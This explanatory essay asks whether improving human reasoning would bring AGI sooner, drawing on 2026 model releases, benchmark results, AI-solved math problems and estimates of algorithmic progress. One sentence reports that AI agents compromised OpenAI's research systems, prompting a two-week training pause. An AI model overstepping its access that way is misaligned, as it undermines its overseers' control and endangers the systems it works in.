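# Whether improving human reasoning would speed up progress on artificial general intelligence

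## What would count as speeding up AGI by thinking better?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, from writing software to planning a business or proving a theorem. Researchers at several large companies are trying to build it. They pick problems, design experiments and argue over what the results mean, so AGI might come sooner if they reasoned better. But if they are mostly waiting for computing power, better reasoning would change little. People disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "AGI", "better" and "sooner" mean.

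### Whether AGI is already here

Some industry leaders say that AGI has already arrived. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI's launch materials do not formally claim AGI, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester recounts the exchange in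 *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, whose title states its own position.

Much of the disagreement is over the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which requires both breadth and the ability to work without step-by-step direction. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, an unchanged system could meet the definition because the labour market changed. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales objected that there must still be trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That is a good objection to the claim that Astra has every human ability, but a weaker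 one if the definition requires only most cognitive work.

Test scores have not settled the matter either. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. People solve essentially all of the games. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard rules, which erase that reasoning after every move. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, said that even the higher score does not prove AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound. Information Age reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also suggested that it is "sort of" here.

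The question about human reasoning is much the same whoever is right, because even if Astra is AGI, one can still ask whether better reasoning would have produced it earlier and whether it would speed up whatever comes next. But the dispute does make the date of AGI's arrival a less reliable measure of progress, since informed people can look at the same model and disagree about whether that date has passed.

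### One turn of the research cycle

An AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. AI researchers train it by showing it data or letting it attempt tasks, and adjusting the values to improve its outputs. They look for better ways to do this, and most of their work follows a repeating cycle.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same data if it were trained on easy examples before hard ones. The idea might come from a paper, an odd-looking graph or an analogy with schoolchildren. Forming the idea is almost entirely thinking, and so is choosing it over the dozen others she had that month.

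Next she designs an experiment. She can't afford to try the idea on a full-sized model, so she uses small ones, and has to guess how small they can be and still provide evidence about large ones. For a fair comparison, she needs the same model trained with the same computing power (researchers say "compute") on the same data in random order. She also needs to repeat each run, because two runs that differ only in their random starting values will end with slightly different scores.

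Then someone, increasingly an AI agent, writes the code. Reasoning matters here mainly because it helps avoid mistakes. For example, a bug that shuffles the data in both versions would produce a convincing but false finding that order makes no difference.

During the training run, the chips do the computation. She watches for signs that the run has gone wrong and she should stop it early, and otherwise waits.

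Suppose the ordered data does one percent better. The gain could be luck, or it could come from her spending two weeks adjusting the settings for the new method and only an afternoon on the old one. It could also be real in small models but disappear in large ones. Interpretation is the step where she decides which explanation to believe and whether another experiment would distinguish between them.

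Finally, someone has to decide whether to scale the idea up by using it in a large, expensive training run. Axios reports that Astra's run used more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI models train. Scaling up a bad idea to that size can cost far more than the small experiments that led to the decision, and rejecting a good idea may delay its use for years.

So reasoning enters at every step, but it matters most in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results. Researchers call skill at these three things "research taste". OpenAI sorts its research into much the same stages, using a framework from the research group Epoch AI. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's AI agents took on more of the implementation and experimentation between January and August 2026 but rarely did high-level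 planning, and people still set the priorities and assessed the results. Errors at one step also affect later ones. A badly designed experiment wastes the run that follows, and the misleading result then shapes the next idea.

The cycle uses researchers' time, compute, data and money. It needs compute both for the small experiments and for the large training runs. Money buys the other inputs, but with delays, because chips take time to make and good researchers take years to train. The bottleneck is the input so scarce that adding more of the others helps little. If the researcher above has forty sound experiments planned and chips for only four, a forty-first plan adds nothing. Better judgment about which four to run may still help a good deal, though economic models differ on how much it helps when the supply of chips is fixed.

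The number of chips any one project gets is partly a human decision. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models after tests indicated that Astra could have advanced hacking abilities. Help Net Security reports that those models' share of the company's GPUs fell by about 59% the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by about 17%. That increase made up for most of the drop, so total compute barely changed.

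### Better in what way, and faster by what measure?

"Better reasoning" can mean more capable individual researchers. Human intelligence amplification refers to methods that would make people substantially more intelligent, such as embryo selection or brain implants. A much more capable researcher might see, before running any experiments, why the order of the data would stop mattering in a large model.

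Thinking better can also mean having better habits and methods, without any increase in intelligence. A researcher without unusual talent could write down her prediction before a run, tune the old method as much as the new one, and refuse to believe a one-percent gain until she has seen it several times.

Thinking better can also mean that a group organises itself better. Perhaps another team in the same building tried easy-to-hard ordering last spring, found nothing and told nobody. The researcher could learn this from a shared record of failed experiments, but not through brilliance or careful statistics.

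These improvements are worth considering separately because they differ greatly in cost and delay. A laboratory can adopt a new habit this year, while an embryo selected today would take more than two decades to become a researcher. Each improvement also needs its own evidence. Proof that highly intelligent people do better research would not show that a course in statistics helps, and the success of such a course would be little evidence on whether laboratories should share their failures.

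"Faster" has several meanings too. Most people care about the date of a milestone, such as AGI under some agreed definition. Definitions are a problem, and dates also move for reasons unrelated to how well anyone thinks. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. Earlier in the summer, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

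A steadier measure is the rate of algorithmic progress, or how quickly better methods increase what a fixed amount of compute can achieve. If a new training method reaches last year's test score with half the compute, methods have become twice as efficient in a year. This measure excludes gains from buying more chips, so it is a better guide to what researchers contribute.

Another measure is how much experimental compute a researcher uses to reach a given result. If one researcher typically needs twenty training runs to find a worthwhile improvement and a colleague needs ten runs of the same size, the colleague has a compute multiplier of two, meaning she needs half the compute for the same finding. Of the three measures, this one is the closest to reasoning and the easiest to test, because several people can be given the same problem and the same compute budget.

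A large gain on one measure can be a modest gain on another. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a milestone needs sixteen times (four doublings) as much "effective compute" as the best current model used, where effective compute is the physical amount multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If new chips and better methods each provide one doubling a year, the milestone is two years away. If better reasoning then makes the methods improve twice as fast, while the supply of chips grows as before, there are three doublings a year and the milestone is sixteen months away. Doubling the speed of algorithmic progress has shortened the wait by a third. A researcher with a compute multiplier of two would not necessarily achieve even that much, since slow code, missing data or an indecisive manager could hold up her findings.

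### Why an idea might be missing

Most discussions of the subject include two competing explanations for slow progress. The "missing ideas" view is that strong AI needs concepts or methods nobody has found yet. The "limited cognition" view is that the needed ideas are within reach, and progress is slow because people think too slowly, too narrowly or with too many errors.

John McCarthy, who gave the field of artificial intelligence its name in the 1950s, thought that AI might be a problem that brilliance could solve, "so that all we lack is one Einstein", the journalist George Johnson (1984) reports in *The State of the Art*. But McCarthy considered it more likely that AI was a difficult science like genetics and could take just as long. A better-known quip credited to him, which circulates in several wordings, puts the requirement at 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of a Manhattan Project, the American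 wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Einstein here represents progress made by thinking about facts that are largely available already, while the Manhattan Project represents work that takes money, machinery and thousands of people once the main idea exists.

In later lecture slides, McCarthy wrote that human-level AI most likely needed "fundamental new ideas", and that neither computers a thousand times faster nor bigger neural nets (the kind of program behind today's models) would be enough. Later events count against at least some of this. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to very large-scale training combined with reinforcement learning, although that approach clearly relies on ideas as well as computing power.

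The "missing ideas" and "limited cognition" views can both be correct, since people may lack an idea because of limits in their own reasoning. For example, the relevant facts may already be in published papers, but no one has thought hard enough to put them together. Better reasoners would then find the idea sooner. But an idea could also be missing because it only becomes visible in the behaviour of models above a certain size, which nobody could afford to train until recently. Better reasoning would have done little to produce that idea.

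McCarthy's comparison with genetics contains both kinds of delay. About a century passed between Gregor Mendel's experiments on pea plants and the discovery of the structure of DNA. Part of the delay was a failure of attention, because biologists mostly ignored Mendel's work from its publication in 1866 until 1900, although they could have read it at any time. But to find the structure of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick relied on X-ray images that no one in Mendel's day could have made, however clever they were.

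The boundary between progress limited by thinking and progress limited by experiments can shift a little. An ingenious researcher may find a cheap experiment that answers a question everyone assumed needed an expensive one, in which case the limit was thinking. How often this happens in AI is an empirical question, and much of the case for better reasoning depends on the answer.

### Same compute and money, better reasoning

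The useful comparison is between two worlds with the same chips, budgets and number of researchers, where the researchers in one world reason better. The better reasoners may run different experiments, but they don't get more compute. If they reach a milestone earlier, improve their methods faster or need less compute for each finding, better reasoning has sped up the work. This comparison is somewhat artificial because, in practice, better results would attract more money, and better reasoners might decide that AGI development should go more slowly.

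Without such a restriction, though, it is easy to credit the wrong cause. OpenAI has counted experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and Help Net Security reports that the figure reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI noted that the rise coincided with wider use of its coding agent, Codex, and a larger supply of compute. Neither is a change in how well its researchers think, and badly chosen experiments raise the count as much as well-chosen ones.

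## Is strong AI waiting for missing ideas?

Several people who helped create today's AI methods are among those most convinced that AI lacks an important idea, though they disagree about what it is. Their opponents think existing methods will be enough, given more compute and steady refinement. In 2026 both sides got a lot of new evidence, much of it from puzzle games and pure mathematics.

### The case for a missing idea

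Yann LeCun, who pioneered a kind of neural network used to recognise images, thinks the industry has bet on the wrong kind of model. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. LeCun wants systems with a "world model", which predicts the results of the system's possible actions so that it can test plans before acting. In a talk in spring 2026, according to Brown University (2026), he called the industry's expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". His company, AMI Labs, had recently raised over $1 billion to build the alternative. In a Paris lecture transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also names consistent memory, planning and reasoning as missing.

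LeCun supports this with a calculation, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on November 30, 2026, in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words). At three bytes each, that is a little under 100 terabytes, and a typical LLM trains on much of it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in all. He concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI.

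The arithmetic is right but isn't enough to support the conclusion. A byte of vision carries much less information than a byte of text, because most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment before. People born blind also grow up as intelligent as anyone else without any of that data. LeCun's more practical argument is stronger. The French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at the 2026 RAISE Summit he pointed out that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, yet we still have no domestic robots, and machines can't do what a 10-year-old can. That gap is real, but how much it matters depends on whether AGI has to handle physical work as well as most cognitive work.

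Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 podcast interview that LLMs learn what a person would say, when they should be learning what will happen. In his view, they have no goal in the outside world and don't learn from experience after training ends. He expects systems that do learn from experience to overtake LLMs.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), appeared on the same podcast two months later. In Patel's interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he calls 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could reliably improve their models by adding data and compute. He says that data is finite, and that the scale is already so large that multiplying it by 100 would make a difference but not transform everything. So he thinks the field is back in an age of research, "just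 with big computers".

Sutskever thinks the basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people do, meaning that what they learn in one setting carries over poorly to another. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a head start in sight and movement, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them quickly and robustly. That suggests to him that human brains have a better general way of learning. He has opinions about what it is, but said he couldn't discuss them. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than people think, in which case part of what is missing would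 be compute.

Investors have put a lot of money into the search for new ideas. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories, founded over two years, that have raised a combined $23 billion. Not all of these laboratories share Sutskever's diagnosis. SSI has raised a reported $8 billion, but it had released no model, product or paper by mid-November 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has found anything.

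Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, goes further in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He thinks that human intelligence rests on a fairly simple learning algorithm that differs from the one behind LLMs and that nobody has worked out yet. Part of his evidence is that people developed language, science and technology without an earlier civilisation's texts to copy. He expects that once someone has the algorithm working, it will take at most thirty person-years of research to get from a system that looks unimpressive to one far beyond human ability. A handful of people could do that much work in a few years.

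Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026), which defends work on human intelligence amplification against the objection that AGI will arrive first, is more cautious. Benson-Tilsen argues that nobody has good grounds for being very confident that most or all of the ideas needed for AGI are already here, though he doesn't claim to know that one is missing. He sees two large gaps between AI and people, in learning from few examples and in forming good new concepts. He explains the rapid rise in AI abilities mostly by imitation, since models are skilled roughly where there is plenty of human work to learn from. They have copied what psychologists call "crystallised" intelligence, the knowledge and skills people have worked out, without much of the "fluid" intelligence that produced it. If so, rising test scores are weak evidence that AGI is near.

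Reinforcement learning is a problem for the imitation account. A company can give a model a task whose answers a computer can check, even if nobody there knows how to do the task. A model that learns to do it hasn't copied the skill from anyone. Benson-Tilsen counts this kind of training as an additional cause of progress but thinks most of the progress comes from human demonstration.

The views of these five were common among researchers, at least in 2025. That year a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before any of the 2026 results, and the question covered only scaling. Someone could doubt that scaling alone will work and still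 expect success from scaling combined with the improvements that laboratories routinely make.

### The case for scale and refinement

The best-known argument for relying on compute also comes from Sutton. In his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing compute had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers, he wrote, repeatedly built what they knew about a problem into their programs, which helped at first and was satisfying to do. Then progress stalled, and eventually someone overtook them with a simpler method that used more computation.

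Chess is one of his examples. Many researchers wanted to capture how strong players understand the game, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. A 2026 discussion of the essay on the economics site Econlib adds AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without human openings or strategy, and surpassed systems built on expert knowledge. In language too, general-purpose networks trained on vast amounts of text outperformed earlier programs that relied on rules informed by linguistics.

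The essay's argument leaves room for new ideas. Self-play was an idea, and so was the search method that won at chess. As a reader named Brent Buckner commented under the Econlib article, calling for a better general learning algorithm in no way refutes the lesson. This is how Sutton can hold both of his positions. He thinks LLMs depend too heavily on human knowledge, in the form of text, and that a more general method will beat them as general methods have before. The lesson does count against using a brilliant mind to work out by hand what the machine ought to know.

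The alternative to missing ideas is the view that present methods will reach AGI with more compute and a steady supply of modest improvements. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra fits this view, since OpenAI credits two methods it had already used. In November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue and nobody slows down, but added that they might not. Buckner cites Epoch AI for the claim that compute can keep growing at its recent pace through 2030, and thinks this may be enough for expert-level AI on work that people can do remotely.

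The two camps are hard to separate because nobody has said where refinement ends and a new idea begins. The Econlib article points out that more data alone didn't turn earlier designs into GPT-4. It also took, among other things, a technique in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns from the ratings. That technique could count as a missing idea or as routine improvement. If models start to generalise as well as people after two more years of such changes, both camps will be able to say they expected it.

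### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores show

One argument that strong AI is waiting for missing ideas is that AI can't learn something unfamiliar from little experience. This claim is fairly easy to test, and ARC Prize built the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 for roughly that purpose. OpenAI's models were very bad at them until recently. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. Astra then scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% when it kept its reasoning.

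ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard test, a model can still carry forward any notes it chooses to write, but loses the private reasoning behind them. The lower score therefore measures how well Astra plays when it must also judge what is worth writing down. Astra's score on this test depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move, ranging from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum.

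For the higher score, Astra kept its private reasoning, and a feature called compaction condensed the history when it grew long. Astra then scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six reasoning settings, so the choice of setting hardly mattered. Astra can therefore work out nearly all of these games if it can remember what it has already worked out.

Astra also needed less experience than people did. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who completed each level as its baseline. Astra, at its maximum setting and with its reasoning kept, beat that baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many moves on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from AI. Along the way, Astra wrote compact, code-like notes describing the objects, the rules and its planned steps. ARC Prize calls these notes symbolic world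 models.

This result counts against the view that LLMs cannot, in principle, learn from few examples or form a world model. It counts less strongly against Sutskever's view, because Astra had far more prior training than any person gets. What it learned also stayed within the game and made no lasting change to the model. The result doesn't address LeCun's objection about real-world signals, because the games are two-dimensional puzzles with fixed rules.

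The 37-point gap between the two scores is better evidence on missing ideas than either score alone, because the model was the same in both tests. OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in its own products. When its researchers, puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, switched both on, the model's score on the public games tripled and it wrote a sixth as much text. Much of its apparent inability to learn new rules was due to the settings. The slow step was realising that an existing remedy applied, as the limited-cognition view would predict.

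### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematical problems that experts have failed to solve for decades look like clear cases of missing ideas. If they are, a system that thinks faster but mostly with existing knowledge should solve none of them. It should solve at least some if the ideas are within reach and people have overlooked them.

In spring 2026 the evidence was still thin. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that models were good at finding the easy problems in long lists, with scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures". By August 1, OpenAI had used an early version of Astra on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each but didn't say how many other problems it had tried without success.

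In its October 6 release, OpenAI reported that it had put about 4,000 open problems to a model, and it published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000, though many such problems had been open for decades.

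How the solutions work is more informative than how many there are. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* describes two kinds. Some come from searching a huge space of possibilities. For example, an AI system disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a certain kind of polynomial function can be reversed, by finding a counterexample that was quick to check. Other solutions apply existing techniques that experts on the problem didn't know or hadn't thought to use.

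The unit-distance problem belongs with the second group. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians expected a known arrangement of points to be close to the best possible, so for eighty years they mostly tried to prove that nothing much better existed. The AI showed they were wrong by using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics, to find a better arrangement. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model wasn't specialised for mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine, human mathematicians had substantially improved on the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days. People were evidently able to use the idea once the AI had found it.

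Only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, so a lucky search for one strange object can't explain most of them. Reusing old ideas in new places explains some of the rest. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that two of OpenAI's solutions use a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He says the two problems "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative" even though they reuse the trick.

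The most celebrated result of the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all of the zeros that matter on the centre line of a strip. The model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side, where mathematicians had previously ruled out only a narrowing sliver. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that the same result from a human would mean an instant Fields Medal. Yet the 199-page paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also contains a new technique.

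At least one proof used an entirely new approach. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. The model's proof does not use such a definition.

Some of the missing ideas were already in print, and others appeared after enough thought about the problem. Both support the limited-cognition view. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI published nothing could count against it, though they may just need a better model or more time. Three hours is also only an average, and Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of compute on the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of seven.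 A model that has read most of the mathematical literature is also not much like a mathematician who reasons a little better. The results show that more and broader thinking can find ideas a whole field has missed, but not how much of that thinking a feasible improvement in people would provide.

### Why AI research may be different

Mathematics needs no expensive experiments. Mathematicians can reject most possible approaches at a desk, and a computer can check a finished proof. OpenAI published complete computer-checked proofs for 42% of its October results. AI researchers can reject some ideas for training a model by thinking, but they have to test the rest on scarce chips.

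The problems had also already been clearly stated. Whether the zeta function has a zero in a given region is a precise question with a definite answer, but how to "make models generalise as people do" is not. Part of what is missing may be a better question, and being good at answering precise questions does not guarantee being good at finding them.

Sutskever would accept some of this, but he thinks compute is no longer the main obstacle to research. He says researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them convincingly. Now the computers are large, and there are "more companies than ideas". He points out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current boom, used two GPUs. No experiment in the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, used more than 64, which he reckons would be about two of today's.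 If the next important idea takes as little computing power to demonstrate, then AI research is less dependent on large computers, and more like mathematics, than it seems.

In the interview, Patel objected that the transformer became standard only as people tested it with more and more compute, and asked how SSI, if it had fifty ideas, would know which was the next transformer. Sutskever agreed about the history and replied that SSI has enough compute to convince itself and others. Patel seems to have the stronger argument. AlexNet and the transformer are famous because they went on to work at large scale. To judge how much a small experiment proves, we would also need to know how many ideas looked just as good on a few GPUs and then failed, and Sutskever doesn't give that number.

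### A few large insights or many small ones

Even if strong AI depends on missing ideas, it matters how large those ideas are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could make an enormous difference. His main example was human evolution. The human brain is about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar basic design, yet humans went to the Moon. He concluded that a small team with the right insights might build an AI that gets far ahead of everyone else, especially once it starts improving itself.

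Hanson replied that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements by many people and organisations. He argued that a mind is powerful mainly because it contains a great deal of useful knowledge, which one clever design can't replace. In a 2018 post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, he added that citations are about as concentrated on a few papers in one academic field as in another, and that he saw no good reason to think AI is an exception.

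LLMs provide some evidence for both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. The transformer, a simple design by a few people, displaced decades of specialised work on language, much as Yudkowsky might have hoped. But the models needed most of the internet's text to become useful, which is closer to Hanson's picture of a mind full of accumulated content. They also needed companies that could afford huge numbers of chips, so no small team has pulled ahead of everyone so far, although Byrnes still expects one to.

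Whether AGI needs one large insight or a hundred small ones doesn't by itself determine how much a brilliant thinker would speed up progress. Suppose that 1,000 researchers each have the same small chance of finding the next insight in any given year, and that one of them then becomes fifty times as productive. The group will find insights about 5% faster, whether it needs one or a hundred.

The size of an insight matters when it puts the insight beyond most people's reach. If 999 out of 1,000 researchers could never find it, progress depends almost entirely on the one who could, and making that person more capable, or producing a second, could bring AGI forward by many years. Human intelligence amplification would be most useful in this case. If the work instead consists of small steps that any competent researcher could take, better habits throughout the field are worth more than one genius,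 because they add a little to everyone's output.

Luck also plays a larger part when there are few insights to find. If AGI needs a single insight that arrives at random, with an average wait of ten years, the standard deviation of the wait is ten years. If it needs a hundred such insights, one after another, with the same average total wait, the standard deviation falls to one year. In the first case, better reasoning could double each year's chance of success and still produce no visible progress for a decade.

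Small insights are also harder to detect, because telling an improvement half as large from chance takes about four times as many training runs. An improvement as large as the transformer may show up in a few experiments, while a one-percent gain can take a week of compute to confirm or rule out. So if Hanson is right that AI advances mostly through small insights, better reasoners would be more likely to run short of chips for testing their ideas.

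## Did past progress come from better ideas or more computing power?

Where AI improved because researchers found better methods, better reasoners could have sped up that progress, but only to the extent that the methods came from thinking rather than from experiments that also needed chips. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much methods and chips each contributed, but the two contributions are hard to separate.

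### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by dividing the compute an old method needs to reach some score by the compute a new method needs to reach the same score. If a method from 2024 needs 1,000 units of compute to get 70% on a test and a method from 2026 needs 250, efficiency has quadrupled in two years, a rate of doubling every year.

In other parts of computing, better algorithms have often mattered about as much as better hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace that covered chess, Go, physics simulations and some other problems. Grace found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, though she thought her examples probably overstated the gains from algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test in which modern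 programs for solving logic problems, run on old computers, solved about as many problems as old programs run on modern computers.

Language models are more awkward, partly because tests go out of date so quickly. A test that separates this year's models may be impossible for all the models of five years ago. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

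C = k × log(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb, the compute needed to reach the same C falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of models, each trained at several sizes with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. So the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

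The estimate of six has a range of 1 to 50. Most of the uncertainty is in k, because if extra compute does little for a model, better methods must explain more of its improvement. One of the three families gives an annual gain of fourfold and another gives twentyfold. The same figures also give a rough split between methods and compute. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and better methods would have produced about 0.3 of that with no extra compute. That is slightly more than half, but the range for methods is 0.1 to 0.5, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

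Other estimates are lower. Byrnes lists three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), all between about threefold and fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because one is based on training compute, another on prices, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

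### Anthropic's account

Outsiders have to estimate how much computing power was used to train most commercial models, but the companies know. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and says that public estimates have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimated recent models more than older ones, they have attributed gains to computing power that came from better algorithms. Their figures for the rate of progress would still be right if they had overestimated every model by the same factor.

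Kaplan also published figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904. On a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, while a later model, o3, scores 149 with almost the same loss. Since the losses are so close, most of the difference in capability must come from later training, especially reinforcement learning. That training depended on a good idea but also used compute, so the gain can't be credited entirely to either.

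Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because companies also need compute for research experiments, and the efficiency ratio covers only the final training. A method that halves the compute needed for training counts as algorithmic progress whether its inventor found it by reasoning or by running thousands of experiments. So even if nearly all recent progress came from better methods, better thinking may have accounted for much less of it.

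The same ambiguity affects a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

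*Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as one with none, because the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for improvements they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

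Most of the missing progress seems to depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with model size. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to an early form of the transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale. That progress totals a factor of 3,360, well short of 22,000, and the estimate rests on experiments with models far smaller than those used in the 2023 runs.

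This makes it hard to see how anyone could have found the largest gain by thought alone. Suppose a researcher had invented the transformer in 2005. On the computers she could afford, it would have looked like a useful improvement, but she could not have deduced from the design that its advantage would grow to several hundredfold at larger scale. No theory predicted this, so people had to find out by training larger models. An idea can even do harm at small scale and help at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, and a sensible researcher with few chips would reject such an idea.

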